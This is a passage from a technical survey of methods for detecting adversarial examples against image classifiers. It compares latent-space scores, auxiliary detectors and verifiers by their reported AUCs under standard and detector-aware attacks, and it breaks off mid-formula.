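Most of these detectors follow the same procedure:

1. Choose one or more layers of the trained classifier.
2. Run clean training images through the network and record the activations at each chosen layer.
3. Pool the activations into a shorter vector.
4. Fit a description of each class to these vectors, such as their mean and spread.
5. Run the new input through the network and compute a score for how badly it fits the description.
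6. Set the threshold on clean images that played no part in step 4. To flag 5% of ordinary inputs, choose the score that 5% of these images exceed.

Pooling matters because convolutional layers are large. A layer might have 64 channels, each an 8 by 8 grid of activations, for a total of 4,096 numbers. Averaging each grid leaves 64 numbers. This reduces the number of distinct covariance matrix entries to estimate from about 8.4 million to 2,080. But if an attack raises a channel's activations in one corner of the image and lowers them equally in another, the average does not change.

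None of these steps requires adversarial examples, but developers who combine scores from several layers often choose each layer's weight by training on known attacks. The table lists the main scores and the trace that their designers expect an attack to leave.

| Score | Expected trace of an attack | Layers | Adversarial examples needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | Few training images of the predicted class nearby | Last hidden layer | No, if used alone |
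| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Neighbours that all lie at similar distances | All | Yes |
| Mahalanobis distance | A position far from every class mean, relative to the spread of the classes | Several | Yes, for the layer weights |
| Nearest-neighbour agreement | Neighbours with labels other than the predicted one | All | No |
| Latent neighbourhood graph | A neighbourhood like those of known adversarial examples | Last hidden layer | Yes |
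| Layer inconsistency | A sudden jump at a few layers | Several, and the output | No |
| Contrastive heads | A position outside tightly packed class clusters | Selected layers | No |

### Kernel density

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, started from the assumption that adversarial examples lie off the data manifold. They expected the manifold to be simpler in the last hidden layer than in pixel space, so they measured how densely training images surround the input there. If the classifier assigns x to class t, and X_t is the set of training images of that class, the density is

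K(x) = Σ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(x_i)‖² / σ²), summed over all x_i in X_t.

An input with a low density is suspicious. With σ = 1, a training image at distance 1 contributes 0.37 to the sum and one at distance 3 contributes only 0.0001, so only close neighbours count. The bandwidth σ sets how close they must be. If σ is too small, the density is almost zero except right next to a training image, and many ordinary inputs look suspicious. If σ is too large, the density hardly varies.

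Feinman and colleagues followed a few handwritten digits through an attack that changes the image in many small steps. As they had expected, the attack moved the representation towards the wrong class. The representation's density under the original class fell and its density under the wrong class rose, and the two usually crossed at about the point where the label changed.

They also compared each adversarial example with a copy of the same image that had noise of about the same size added. On CIFAR-10, 90% of the examples from the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a very small change that produces an error, had a lower latent density than the noisy copy. The share was 70% for the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single large step along the sign of the gradient. If latent density did not distinguish attacks from noise, the share would be about 50%, so it does separate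 them, though not by much for FGSM.

The score should work when the adversarial example is far from the images of the predicted class. Feinman and colleagues describe two cases where it may not. The example may lie near the boundary and close to both classes, or it may sit in a pocket close to the wrong class and far from the boundary. For the first case, they added a measure of the network's uncertainty under random dropout. The combined detector had an AUC of 0.93 on MNIST, 0.86 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

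Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, tested density alone. On CIFAR-10, density had an AUC of 0.65 against FGSM and 0.91 against an attack of the Carlini–Wagner type. The basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats small FGSM steps, was harder to detect when it stopped as soon as the label changed (AUC 0.68) than when it always ran for 50 steps (AUC 0.99).

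### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Ma and colleagues argue that density can fail to detect an adversarial example because it doesn't measure how a point's neighbours are arranged. They give an artificial example of two points with the same density and the same average distance to 50 neighbours. The neighbours of one point lie roughly along a line, while those of the other spread out in several directions.

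Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) captures this difference by measuring how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance. Let F(r) be the share of samples within distance r of the input. At distance r, the LID is

r · F′(r) / F(r).

If the samples fill an m-dimensional surface evenly, F(r) grows like r^m and the formula gives m. The two-nearest-neighbour estimate of a manifold's dimension uses the same relation. For a single input with distances r_1, …, r_k to its k nearest neighbours, Ma and colleagues estimate

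LID(x) = −1 / [(1/k) Σ log(r_i / r_k)].

They expect an adversarial example to have a high value because its neighbours should come from more than one class manifold and together span more dimensions than any one of those manifolds.

To save time, the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) detector searches for neighbours in a random batch of only 100 training images, and on CIFAR-10 it uses the nearest 20. Such a batch contains about 10 images per class, so at least half of the 20 neighbours usually belong to other classes. The estimate therefore probably reflects how much closer the input is to its own class than to the others, and can hardly be the dimension of a single class manifold. Suppose an ordinary input has 10 neighbours at distance 1 and 10 at distance 5, which gives an LID of 1.2. An adversarial example between classes might have 10 neighbours at distance 3 and 10 at distance 5,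 which gives 3.9. This interpretation would explain why the score worked best near the output, where a trained network has separated the classes.

The detector computes one LID value per layer and feeds them to a logistic regression, which learns a weight for each value. Ma and colleagues trained it on three versions of each image: the original, a noisy copy and an adversarial example. The first two were labeled as non-adversarial, so the detector learns not to flag noise. On CIFAR-10, the AUC was 0.82 against FGSM and 0.99 against a Carlini–Wagner-type attack, both well above the AUCs for density alone.

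### Mahalanobis distance

Density and LID use straight-line distance, which counts every direction equally, but activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose the vectors of one class have mean (0, 0), a variance of 4 along the first axis (standard deviation 2) and 0.25 along the second (standard deviation 0.5), and no correlation. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both at a distance of 2 from the mean. However, the first is one standard deviation away, while the second is four standard deviations away, and few members of the class would lie that far out.

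The Mahalanobis distance measures length in standard deviations. For a class with mean μ_c and covariance matrix Σ, it is

d_c(x) = √[(φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)].

In the example, the squared distances are 2²/4 = 1 and 2²/0.25 = 16, so the distances are 1 and 4. The formula gives more weight to deviations in low-variance directions, where adversarial perturbations should appear if the off-manifold argument is right.

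Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) built a detector on this distance in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. They compute a mean for each class but a single covariance matrix for all classes, and score an input by its squared distance from the nearest class mean. They justify the shared matrix by relating it to the classifier's last layer. If φ(x) is normally distributed within each class, with the same covariance, the quadratic terms cancel in the log-odds between any two classes. The log-odds are then a linear function of φ(x), as in a softmax output layer.

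Normally distributed activations would lead to a softmax classifier, but a network can have a softmax classifier without them. Lee and colleagues therefore checked the idea by labelling test images with the nearest class mean, and matched the accuracy of the network's own output. This result shows that the means and the covariance separate the classes well, but not that distances far from the mean follow a normal distribution, which is what matters for a detector. Setting the threshold on clean images avoids most of this problem, because the false positive rate is then correct whatever the distribution.

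Before scoring an input, the detector shifts it slightly toward the nearest class, which tends to help ordinary inputs more than abnormal ones. It also average-pools the features at several layers, computes a score for each layer, and adds the scores using weights from a logistic regression.

The table gives Lee and colleagues' AUCs for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. In each cell, the first figure is for a detector tuned on the attack it was tested on, and the second is for one tuned only on FGSM. DeepFool is an attack that repeatedly moves an input towards the nearest decision boundary.

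| Score | BIM | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density with the network's confidence | 0.82 / 0.16 | 0.81 / 0.77 | 0.56 / 0.56 |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | 0.96 / 0.95 | 0.89 / 0.72 | 0.82 / 0.78 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 1.00 / 0.99 | 0.92 / 0.78 | 0.96 / 0.94 |

An AUC of 0.16 is much worse than guessing, and it means that detector usually rated BIM examples as less suspicious than ordinary images. This is probably because the detector had learned from FGSM to treat low confidence as suspicious, while BIM can make the network very confident in the wrong label. A detector tuned on one attack can therefore learn a rule that misranks examples from another.

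The Mahalanobis detector picks the nearest class separately at each layer, so its score can miss attacked images whose nearest class differs between layers. An attacked picture of a cat might look like a typical cat in an early layer and like a typical dog in the last one. Both distances would then be small, and the detector would accept the image.

### Agreement among nearest neighbours

*Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) looks for this kind of disagreement. At every layer, the method finds the 75 training images whose representations are most similar to that of the input x. For each candidate label j, it counts how many of these neighbours, over all layers, have a different label. This count, α(x, j), can range from 0 to 300 for a network with four layers.

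The method then compares α(x, j), the number of input x's neighbours whose label is not j, with counts from a calibration set of several hundred clean, labelled images. For each calibration image, it counts the neighbours whose label differs from the image's true label. The p-value of label j is the share of calibration images whose count is at least α(x, j). For example, if 60 of an input's 300 neighbours have a label other than "stop sign", and 30 of 750 calibration images have a count of 60 or more, the p-value of "stop sign" is 0.04. The method predicts the label with the highest p-value, and that p-value is the prediction's credibility. Low credibility means that few clean images have as many neighbours with a different label.

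With this construction, the credibility threshold limits the false-alarm rate. A detector that rejects inputs with a credibility below 0.05 will wrongly reject at most about 5% of ordinary inputs, provided they resemble the calibration set. Papernot and McDaniel do not report an AUC. They found that most adversarial images of traffic signs had a credibility below 0.5, but by the same reasoning, a threshold of 0.5 could reject up to half of all ordinary images.

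Low credibility does not always indicate an attack, because images that are hard to classify can also receive it. High credibility was more informative. Papernot and McDaniel looked for MNIST and SVHN test images where their method's prediction had high credibility but differed from the recorded label. In the cases they show, either the recorded label was wrong or the image was ambiguous.

They also used the neighbours to correct the network's labels. On the traffic signs, this raised accuracy from 3.0% to 74.5% for Carlini–Wagner examples, but only from 6.5% to 13.6% for BIM examples. Fewer neighbours agreed with the network's wrong label for Carlini–Wagner examples, so the true label could still get the most votes.

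### A graph of neighbours

A neighbour count does not capture how the neighbours lie relative to one another. *Adversarial Example Detection Using Latent Neighborhood Graph* (Abusnaina, Wu and colleagues, 2021) proposed a detector that also uses these relations. The detector works only with the last hidden layer, so it needs less computation than searching for neighbours at every layer.

The detector keeps a reference set of clean images and an adversarial version of each. For a new input, it collects the five nearest reference images and then the five nearest neighbours of each of those. These images and the input become the nodes of a graph. The detector links the input to every other node and uses a learned function of distance to determine which of the other nodes to link to each other. A graph neural network then classifies the whole graph as ordinary or adversarial. Being surrounded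 by known adversarial examples is an obvious sign that an input is adversarial, but the network can also learn less obvious patterns.

On CIFAR-10, Abusnaina and colleagues trained and tested detectors on the same attack and obtained AUCs of 0.91 for PGD and 0.84 for AutoAttack. Training on Carlini–Wagner examples instead lowered these to 0.63 and 0.58. Removing the adversarial images from the reference set while still training on PGD lowered the AUC against PGD only from 0.91 to 0.86, so training on the attack evidently matters more than having its examples in the reference set. On ImageNet, changing the training attack had a smaller effect, lowering the AUC against PGD from 0.98 to 0.90.

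### Jumps between layers

In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) assume that an attack changes the representation only moderately at most layers, and that the squared change per activation grows sharply from one layer to the next at only a few. Their method uses no adversarial examples or stored neighbours.

A detector cannot measure these changes directly because it does not have the original image. Yun and colleagues therefore train small networks, using only clean images, to reconstruct the activations of earlier layers from those of the last hidden layer. For an ordinary picture of a cat, the early and late activations are related in a way that these networks can learn. If an attack makes the late activations resemble those for a dog while the early ones still resemble those for a cat, the networks will reconstruct the early activations poorly.

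Let e_1, …, e_n be the squared reconstruction errors at n layers, and let p be the result of applying softmax to them, which turns them into shares that add up to 1. The recovery score is

(log n − H(p)) · log(average error),

where H is the entropy, a measure of how evenly the shares are spread. Errors of 2, 2 and 2 give a score of 0, because the first factor is zero when the errors are equal. Errors of 1, 1 and 4 have the same average but give 0.51. The score is therefore high when the errors are both large and concentrated in a few layers. This only works as intended if the average error is above 1. Below that its logarithm is negative, and concentrating the errors lowers the score.

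Yun and colleagues add a logit-layer test because there is no later layer from which to reconstruct the output. The test applies a few learned transformations to the image and compares the change in the output to the change in the hidden layers. A large change in the output with little change in the hidden layers suggests the image is adversarial.

The detector combines the two scores by converting each into standard deviations from the median for clean images, squaring the results and adding them. An input whose recovery score is higher than 97.7% of clean scores is two standard deviations above the median and adds 4 to the total. Because of the squaring, one whose score is lower than 97.7% of clean scores also adds 4, so the detector also flags images that are unusually easy to reconstruct.

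| Test (AUC on CIFAR-10) | FGSM | PGD | Carlini–Wagner | AutoAttack | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery | 0.999 | 0.969 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.854 |
| Logit layer | 0.975 | 0.986 | 0.971 | 0.996 | 0.975 |
| Combined | 0.999 | 0.994 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.960 |

On ImageNet, the combined score had AUCs of 0.976 against FGSM, 1.000 against PGD and 0.912 against Carlini–Wagner. The detector's overhead, described as minimal in the title, is small compared with that of the rival methods. But for the CIFAR-10 network, the detector adds 2.59 million parameters, about 1.5 times as many as the classifier has.

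### Contrastive heads

The scores above use the classifier's latent representations unchanged. Early and middle layers need not separate the classes, so an adversarial example may not stand out there. In *Pulling Back the Curtain*, Mizrahi, Lapid and Sipper (2025) attach a small network, or head, to each chosen layer to make the classes more distinct. The classifier's weights stay fixed, so its predictions do not change.

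Each head reduces the layer's activations to a short vector and scales it to length 1, so every image becomes a point on a sphere. The head also learns a centre for each class. During training, it adds a fixed margin to the angle between an image and its own class centre. For example, with a margin of 30 degrees, an image 20 degrees from its own centre counts as 50 degrees away, so it must be more than 50 degrees from every other centre to be classified correctly with the margin. This training packs each class tightly and leaves gaps between the classes. Mizrahi and colleagues expect even a small adversarial shift to move an image visibly out of its cluster.

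After training, they keep the heads that best separate the classes on clean validation images and pass these heads' output to an existing detector, such as Papernot and McDaniel's. They call the method unsupervised because it needs no adversarial examples, but training the heads requires class labels for the clean images.

They tested it on CIFAR-10, six ImageNet classes and a dataset of 45 kinds of mammals, with two convolutional networks and a vision transformer. The attacks were PGD, Carlini–Wagner and AutoAttack, with L-infinity limits of 8/255 and 16/255 where the attack takes a limit. They report the highest average F1 score among detectors that need no adversarial examples. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged inputs that are adversarial) and recall (the share of adversarial inputs that are flagged). It depends on the detection threshold and on how common attacks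 are in the test, so it isn't comparable with the AUCs of the other methods.

### Which layers carry the signal

The layers that best reveal attacks have differed between studies. In Ma and colleagues' 12-layer CIFAR-10 network, the LID of adversarial examples was hardly distinguishable in the convolutional layers, but it became distinguishable in the dense layers near the end and differed most at the softmax output. Lee and colleagues found almost the opposite with the Mahalanobis distance on a DenseNet, where scores from early layers often detected DeepFool examples better than the score from the final layer.

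The choice of distance may explain part of this. In early layers, ordinary differences in colour and brightness probably account for most of the straight-line distance between images, so a faint perturbation barely changes it. The Mahalanobis distance divides by the variance in each direction, so a small change can increase it noticeably in a direction where natural images hardly vary.

The size of the perturbation probably matters too. Papernot and McDaniel used plain cosine similarity, yet found that adversarial traffic signs already had neighbours with more varied labels in the early layers. Their FGSM and BIM attacks could change each pixel value by up to 0.1, about three times the usual limit of 8/255, which may be enough to disturb even the first layers.

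Yun and colleagues attribute the differences to the attack. On CIFAR-10, FGSM, Carlini–Wagner and AutoAttack produced sharp peaks in the reconstruction error at particular layers, while PGD and Square Attack produced flatter curves. They conclude that the latter two mainly affect the output. Their ImageNet results do not fit this well, since the recovery test had an AUC of almost 1 against PGD and did better than the logit-layer test. Where the error jumps seems to depend on the network and the data as well as the attack.

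A developer who does not know the attack in advance therefore has little basis for choosing a single layer. Using several layers is safer, but the developer then needs a way to weight them.

### Tuning on attacks

Lee and colleagues and Ma and colleagues obtain the weights by training on adversarial examples. A developer can easily make these by attacking the classifier, but the weights may suit only the attacks in the training set. The next table shows AUCs on CIFAR-10 for attacks that were not used to train the detector. The first three rows come from Abusnaina and colleagues, who trained on Carlini–Wagner examples, although the neighbour method does not depend on the training attack in their comparison. The last row comes from Yun and colleagues, who used the same type of network and the same limits for FGSM and PGD.

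| Detector | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour agreement | 0.615 | 0.512 | 0.521 | 0.595 |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | 0.712 | 0.613 | 0.556 | 0.661 |
| Latent neighbourhood graph | 0.985 | 0.631 | 0.585 | 0.947 |
| Layer inconsistency (combined) | 0.999 | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.960 |

The three older methods perform close to chance against AutoAttack. Their figures are low because Abusnaina and colleagues made the test deliberately hard, choosing the smallest perturbations that still fooled the classifier more than half the time.

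LID's reported performance varies widely with such choices. Against attacks of the Carlini–Wagner type on CIFAR-10, with detectors trained on that same attack, its AUC was 0.99 in Ma and colleagues' original paper, 0.82 in Lee and colleagues' comparison and 0.56 in Abusnaina and colleagues'. The three teams used different networks and different versions of the attack, and researchers may tune a rival method less carefully than their own. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, also found that LID was ineffective on MNIST and CIFAR-10 against adversarial examples made on a different network and then transferred, an attack that doesn't require knowing that a detector exists.

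The near-perfect figures for layer inconsistency have the advantage of not depending on the choice of training attack. But they come from the method's own designers, as the original 0.99 for LID did. Yun and colleagues tested only convolutional networks, and they expect the detector to do worse against attacks that disturb many layers and the output at once.

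## Auxiliary classifiers trained to flag adversarial inputs

Most scores computed from latent representations are based on an assumption about the trace an attack leaves, such as an unusual distance or a jump between layers. A developer can instead collect attacked images and train a second model, an auxiliary classifier, to distinguish them from clean ones. *GAT* (2019) describes this as the core idea of most detection methods.

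### The common recipe

1. Train the classifier f in the usual way.
2. Attack f on its training images to get adversarial copies.
3. Label the originals "ordinary" and the copies "adversarial".
4. Train the auxiliary classifier to predict these labels.
5. In use, reject the inputs that the auxiliary classifier flags.

The recipe can only work if the two groups differ in some way that a model can learn.

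In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) used a two-sample test to check whether adversarial examples come from the same distribution as ordinary inputs. For most combinations of attack and data, 50 adversarial examples were enough to detect a difference in all 200 repetitions. For an attack on decision trees that classify handwritten digits, even 500 were not enough. The test also compares whole batches, so it cannot identify which input in a batch is adversarial, and an attacker can weaken it by mixing a few adversarial inputs with many ordinary ones.

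### Four early designs

Grosse and colleagues gave the classifier an extra class so that it could judge inputs one at a time. Their network for MNIST had eleven outputs, ten for the digits and one for adversarial inputs. They trained an ordinary network, attacked it, and then trained a new network on batches that were two-thirds ordinary and one-third adversarial. The new network may flag an attacked 7, label it "7" anyway, or label it as another digit, and only the last is a failure. The extra class reduced accuracy on ordinary digits from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%, and the network wrongly flagged about 0.5% of ordinary digits.

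Gong, Wang and Ku (2017), in *Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins*, trained a separate binary network to distinguish adversarial images from clean ones, without changing the original classifier. They report over 99% accuracy. In a second round, they attacked the binary network as well and had difficulty producing adversarial images that evaded it.

Metzen and colleagues attached a small subnetwork to the classifier's hidden layers and trained it to flag adversarial inputs, since an attack should be easier to detect there than in the pixels.

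A cascade also uses hidden layers, but trains a linear classifier for each of several convolutional layers. It accepts an input only if every classifier accepts it, so false alarms add up. If five classifiers each wrongly reject 1% of ordinary inputs, the cascade can wrongly reject up to 5%.

| Design | What the detector reads | Does the original classifier change? |
|---|---|---|
| Extra class | The image | Yes, it needs retraining |
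| Separate binary network | The image | No |
| Subnetwork | Activations in hidden layers | No |
| Cascade | Statistics of convolutional layers | No |

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) soon showed that attackers who know about the detector can evade all four.

### Learning the attacks it was shown

An auxiliary classifier, like layer weights tuned on known attacks, can fail on attacks missing from its training data. Grosse and colleagues trained their eleven-class network on one attack and tested it on another. They used FGSM, which changes every pixel by the same amount, and the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, which changes a few pixels chosen for their effect on the label. The table gives results for MNIST, with an FGSM limit of 0.4.

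| Trained on | Tested on | Flagged | Given a wrong digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | FGSM | 99.99% | 0.01% |
| Saliency map | Saliency map | 83.76% | 16.22% |
| Saliency map | FGSM | 98.45% | 1.33% |
| FGSM | Saliency map | 9.63% | 90.37% |

The last row probably reflects how easy FGSM is to spot on handwritten digits. MNIST images have black backgrounds, and FGSM turns many of the background pixels the same shade of grey. A network can recognise nearly every FGSM example by these grey pixels without learning anything else about attacks. The saliency map attack changed at most 80 of the 784 pixels and left the rest of the background black.

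Training on the saliency map attack generalised to FGSM much better, though at a limit of 0.1 the network still gave 20.8% of the FGSM examples a wrong digit. Grosse and colleagues suggest that saliency map examples lie between the digit classes, while FGSM examples lie in a separate region. They base this on a network trained on the saliency map attack, which also flagged some ordinary digits that it would otherwise have confused with another digit. They do not claim to know why training on one attack generalises and training on the other does not.

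The effect of the extra class also depended on the type of data. On Android malware, where each feature is either present or absent, it did not make the network more accurate under direct attack, but it increased the average number of features changed by the saliency map attack from 2.3 to 5.8.

Training a detector on more attacks only helps it detect those attacks. Later researchers have therefore tried to create training examples that stand in for unknown attacks.

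### Synthetic noise in place of attacks

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Data Using Perturbation Forgery*, train a separate binary network on noise that they generate themselves. Their method starts from a single attack, FGSM:

1. Attack 1,000 images with FGSM and subtract the originals, leaving only the perturbations.
2. Compute the mean and covariance of these perturbations.
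3. For each training batch, shift the mean and covariance by random amounts and draw new noise from the resulting normal distribution.
4. Keep the noise only at sharp edges within the parts of the image that matter most to a viewer or a classifier.
5. Add it to half of the batch and train the detector to separate the two halves.

Unlike an adversarial example, an image with added noise does not have to fool any classifier. A detector trained on such images learns to recognise the noise, whether or not it changes a prediction.

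Wang and colleagues justify the method with a theorem. They model the noise of every attack as a normal distribution and show that, under a common norm limit, these distributions lie within a finite distance of one another. Randomly shifted versions of the FGSM distribution should then cover the others. But this closeness follows almost directly from the norm limit, and it also holds for harmless noise of the same size. The theorem therefore gives little reason to expect the detector to distinguish attacks from harmless noise such as photographic grain, and the case for the method rests on the experiments.

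In those experiments, the attacker knew the classifier but not the detector. On 100 ImageNet classes at ε = 4/255, the detector had AUCs between 0.986 and 0.994 against eight attacks it had not been trained on, including PGD and AutoAttack. Several of the eight closely resemble FGSM but repeat its step many times. Attacks that use generative models are a harder test because their perturbations are uneven and often concentrated around objects. Against five of these, the AUCs ranged from 0.922 to 0.988.

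The edge filter in step 4 accounts for much of the success against generative attacks. Without it, the AUC stayed at 0.987 against one of the five attacks but fell to between 0.52 and 0.72 against the others. Wang and colleagues added the filter because they knew such attacks produce local noise. The detector was not trained on these attacks, but its designers anticipated them, so the result is weaker evidence that it would detect attacks nobody has thought of yet.

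The detector-aware test used CIFAR-10 with the same ε. The attack maximised the sum of the classifier's loss and the detector's loss, weighted equally. The detector's AUC against PGD was 0.917, compared with 0.997 when the attacker ignored the detector, and its average over five attacks was 0.909. The iterative attacks ran for only 10 steps, and ε was half the usual limit for CIFAR-10. A longer search or a different balance between the two losses might lower these figures.

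### Moving a detector to another network

When a developer replaces the classifier, a detector that takes only the image as input can stay in place, but one that uses the classifier's hidden layers cannot, because the new network's activations have different sizes and meanings. In *GraphRectify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) look for a way to reuse a hidden-layer detector without retraining it from scratch.

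Their detector takes activations from four stages of the network and compresses each into a vector of 128 numbers. The four vectors become the nodes of a small graph, with stronger links between more similar vectors, and a graph neural network turns the graph into a score. When the classifier changes, the graph network stays fixed. Only the compression step is retrained, together with a small correction at each stage:

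corrected v = v + 0.1 · tanh(R(v, v_old)).

Here v is the new network's vector for the image, v_old is the old network's vector for the same image, and R is a small trained network. The function tanh lies between −1 and 1, so the correction cannot move any entry by more than 0.1. The old network must run alongside the new one to supply v_old, which adds computation to every prediction.

The training examples came from a 10-step PGD attack on the classifier alone, with ε = 8/255. The test attacks were FGSM, a longer PGD attack and variants of Auto-PGD and Carlini–Wagner, all designed to fool the classifier and the detector together. The adapted detector had an average AUC of 0.877 over three datasets and three changes of network, compared with 0.840 for a detector trained from scratch on the new network and 0.299 for the old detector connected without adaptation. An AUC below 0.5 is possible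 because the attacks pushed the detector's score towards "ordinary".

The benefit of transferring the detector depended on how much data was available for the new network. With 1% of the training data, the detector trained from scratch did better (0.789 against 0.764). With 5% or more, the transferred detector did better on average, and its lead was largest when the new network came from a different family (MobileNetV2 instead of a ResNet).

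The results for individual attacks suggest that the detector-aware test was not very strong. Single-step FGSM reduced the AUC to 0.836, but the 100-step variant of Auto-PGD left it at 0.912, even though a longer search should do at least as much damage. The likely cause is the attack's objective, which adds the classifier's loss to a term for evading the detector. The classifier's loss can keep rising long after the label is wrong, so a long search may use its steps to make the classifier more confident in its error. An attack that stopped raising the classifier's loss once the label changed, and then concentrated on evading the detector, would probably do better.

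### Response profiles of vision-language models

CLIP-style models can compare an image with any text, which gives a detector another source of evidence. To classify a picture of a ship, such a model compares it with captions like "a photo of a ship" and "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest. An attack that makes the model pick the dog caption has to move the image's vector, which also changes the image's similarity to unrelated texts, such as captions about food or plants.

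In *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) use a vision-language model to score an image's similarity to 70 general texts in seven groups, such as animals, vehicles and scenes. They summarise the scores in 43 numbers. Some describe how strongly the image matches each group and whether related texts get similar scores. Others describe how far the scores differ from those for clean images, and how much they change when the image is slightly shifted, blurred or adjusted in contrast. A small auxiliary classifier is trained on these numbers, while the vision-language model stays unchanged.

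The detector was trained on PGD examples and tested on four held-out attacks: Carlini–Wagner, AutoAttack, FGSM with momentum, and a flow attack, which warps the image slightly instead of adding to its pixel values. Across three datasets and three models, the AUCs ranged from 0.90 to 0.998. The flow attack gave the lowest value, which might be expected because it is the least like PGD.

A much simpler detector sometimes did as well as the response-profile detector. It uses only the probability of the model's most likely class and needs no adversarial examples. With one of the three models, it had AUCs of 0.994 or more against all five attacks on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The response-profile detector, trained separately on each attack, scored between 0.982 and 0.999 on the same attacks. On STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, the simple detector's AUCs fell to between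 0.63 and 0.88 with the same model, while the response-profile detector's stayed at 0.97 or above. The response-profile detector is therefore worth using on some datasets but not others. It also makes each prediction about five times slower than the simple detector does, mainly because the model must process four versions of the image.

When the attacks also targeted the detector, its AUC fell to between 0.77 and 0.82 on CIFAR-10 and between 0.81 and 0.86 on STL-10. A detector based on Mahalanobis distance did worse under the same procedure, averaging 0.69 on CIFAR-10.

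### A verifier trained against attacks on itself

All the detectors described so far were trained on examples made without regard to the detector. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, instead generate new examples throughout training to defeat the current version of the detector.

Their detector, the verifier g, starts as a copy of the classifier f. It has the same ten classes and no "adversarial" output. For an image x with true label y, the training procedure picks a wrong label r and searches the L-infinity ball of radius 8/255 for an input u that minimises

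CE(f(u), r) − CE(g(u), y) + 0.05 · G(u, r),

where CE(·, c) is the cross-entropy loss for label c. The first term makes the classifier answer r. The second makes the verifier lose the true label. The third, G, is low when the classifier's late activations resemble those of genuine images of class r. Vashagh and Razavi-Far call these typical activations a class's signature. The verifier then learns to give u its true label y, while the classifier stays fixed.

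At test time, an image's score is 1 minus the probability that the verifier assigns to the classifier's label. The signatures are not used at this stage. The system rejects an image if its score exceeds a threshold, which is set separately for each class to reject about 5% of ordinary images. For example, if the classifier labels an attacked image of a cat "dog" and the verifier assigns "dog" a probability of 0.2, the score is 0.8 and the system will probably reject the image.

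Each test attack targeted both networks. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10, counting only attacks that made the classifier give the intended wrong label.

| Attack | Used in training? | AUC | Successful attacks accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L-infinity 8/255 | Yes | 0.79 | 57% |
| Auto-PGD, L-infinity 8/255 | No | 0.79 | 58% |
| AutoAttack refined with PGD, L-infinity 8/255 | No | 0.79 | 57% |
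| Carlini–Wagner type, L2 3.0 | No | 0.65 | 96% |

The three L-infinity attacks search the same ball by similar means, so a verifier trained on one would be expected to do equally well against the others, as it does. On CIFAR-10, the L2 attack goes well beyond that ball, which extends to an L2 distance of only 1.74. The verifier did much better on STL-10, where it accepted only 38% of the L2 attacks. If the STL-10 images kept their original 96 by 96 pixels, a change of 8/255 per pixel value could reach an L2 distance of 5.2, and an L2 attack of 3.0 would no longer be unusually large. The apparent weakness against another norm may therefore be partly a weakness against larger perturbations.

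Vashagh and Razavi-Far also attacked four other detectors, using each detector's own score to guide the attack. On CIFAR-10, none of the four had an AUC above 0.04, and the Mahalanobis detector's was 0.006. In the response-profile paper, a Mahalanobis detector had an AUC of 0.74 on CIFAR-10 under a detector-aware PGD attack. The two tests used different networks and different versions of the distance, but such a wide gap suggests that the response-profile paper's attacks were much weaker. That paper's other results under detector-aware attacks would probably also fall under attacks like those used on the verifier.

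### Detection or adversarial training of a second classifier

The verifier's training is close to ordinary adversarial training. Both search a small ball for an input that the network misclassifies, then train the network to give that input its true label. The eleven-class network was trained to give attacked digits a separate label, while the verifier is trained only to classify attacked images correctly, not to recognize the attack.

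The ablations, in which Vashagh and Razavi-Far removed one part of the method at a time, support this reading. When they did not train the verifier on attacks against it, its AUC under PGD fell from 0.82 to 0.01. Removing only the signatures, the part of the method that draws on latent representations, raised the AUC from 0.79 to 0.83 on average. The signatures therefore did not help detection, though they did improve the verifier's accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. As is usual with adversarial training, the verifier was less accurate on ordinary images, at 85.7% compared with 93.4% for the classifier.

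Pairing the classifier with the adversarially trained verifier can still be useful. The pair rejects 5.6% of ordinary images. Even if the classifier had labelled all of those correctly, the pair would accept and correctly label about 87.9% of ordinary images, two percentage points more than the verifier would label correctly on its own. The labels come from the classifier, which is more accurate, and the verifier is used only to accept or reject them.

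Under attack, the advantage is much less clear. The system rejected about 43% of successful attacks on CIFAR-10. The L-infinity models that Bunzel compared at the same ε had a mean robust accuracy of 53.4%, which counts correct labels rather than refusals. Many of those models are larger than the verifier, which counts in its favour, but the attacks on the verifier had to produce one particular wrong label, which is harder than producing any wrong label. A fairer comparison would attack an adversarially trained network of the verifier's size on the same images and count how often its label stayed correct.

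## Detectors that alter the input or the network and compare predictions

A developer can also detect attacks by checking how stable a prediction is, which doesn't require modelling the traces that attacks leave. The detector slightly changes the input or the network, runs the classifier again and compares the results. The premise is that a correct prediction stays the same after such a change, while an adversarial example lies in a narrow region where almost any change flips the label. There is some reason to expect this, because many attacks search for the smallest perturbation that works and so stop just past the decision boundary.

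### Switching off parts of the network

Dropout switches off hidden units at random. Developers normally use it only during training, to reduce overfitting. Feinman and colleagues left it on afterwards and ran each image through the network 50 times. If ŷ_t is the vector of class probabilities in pass t, and ȳ is the average of the T vectors, the uncertainty is

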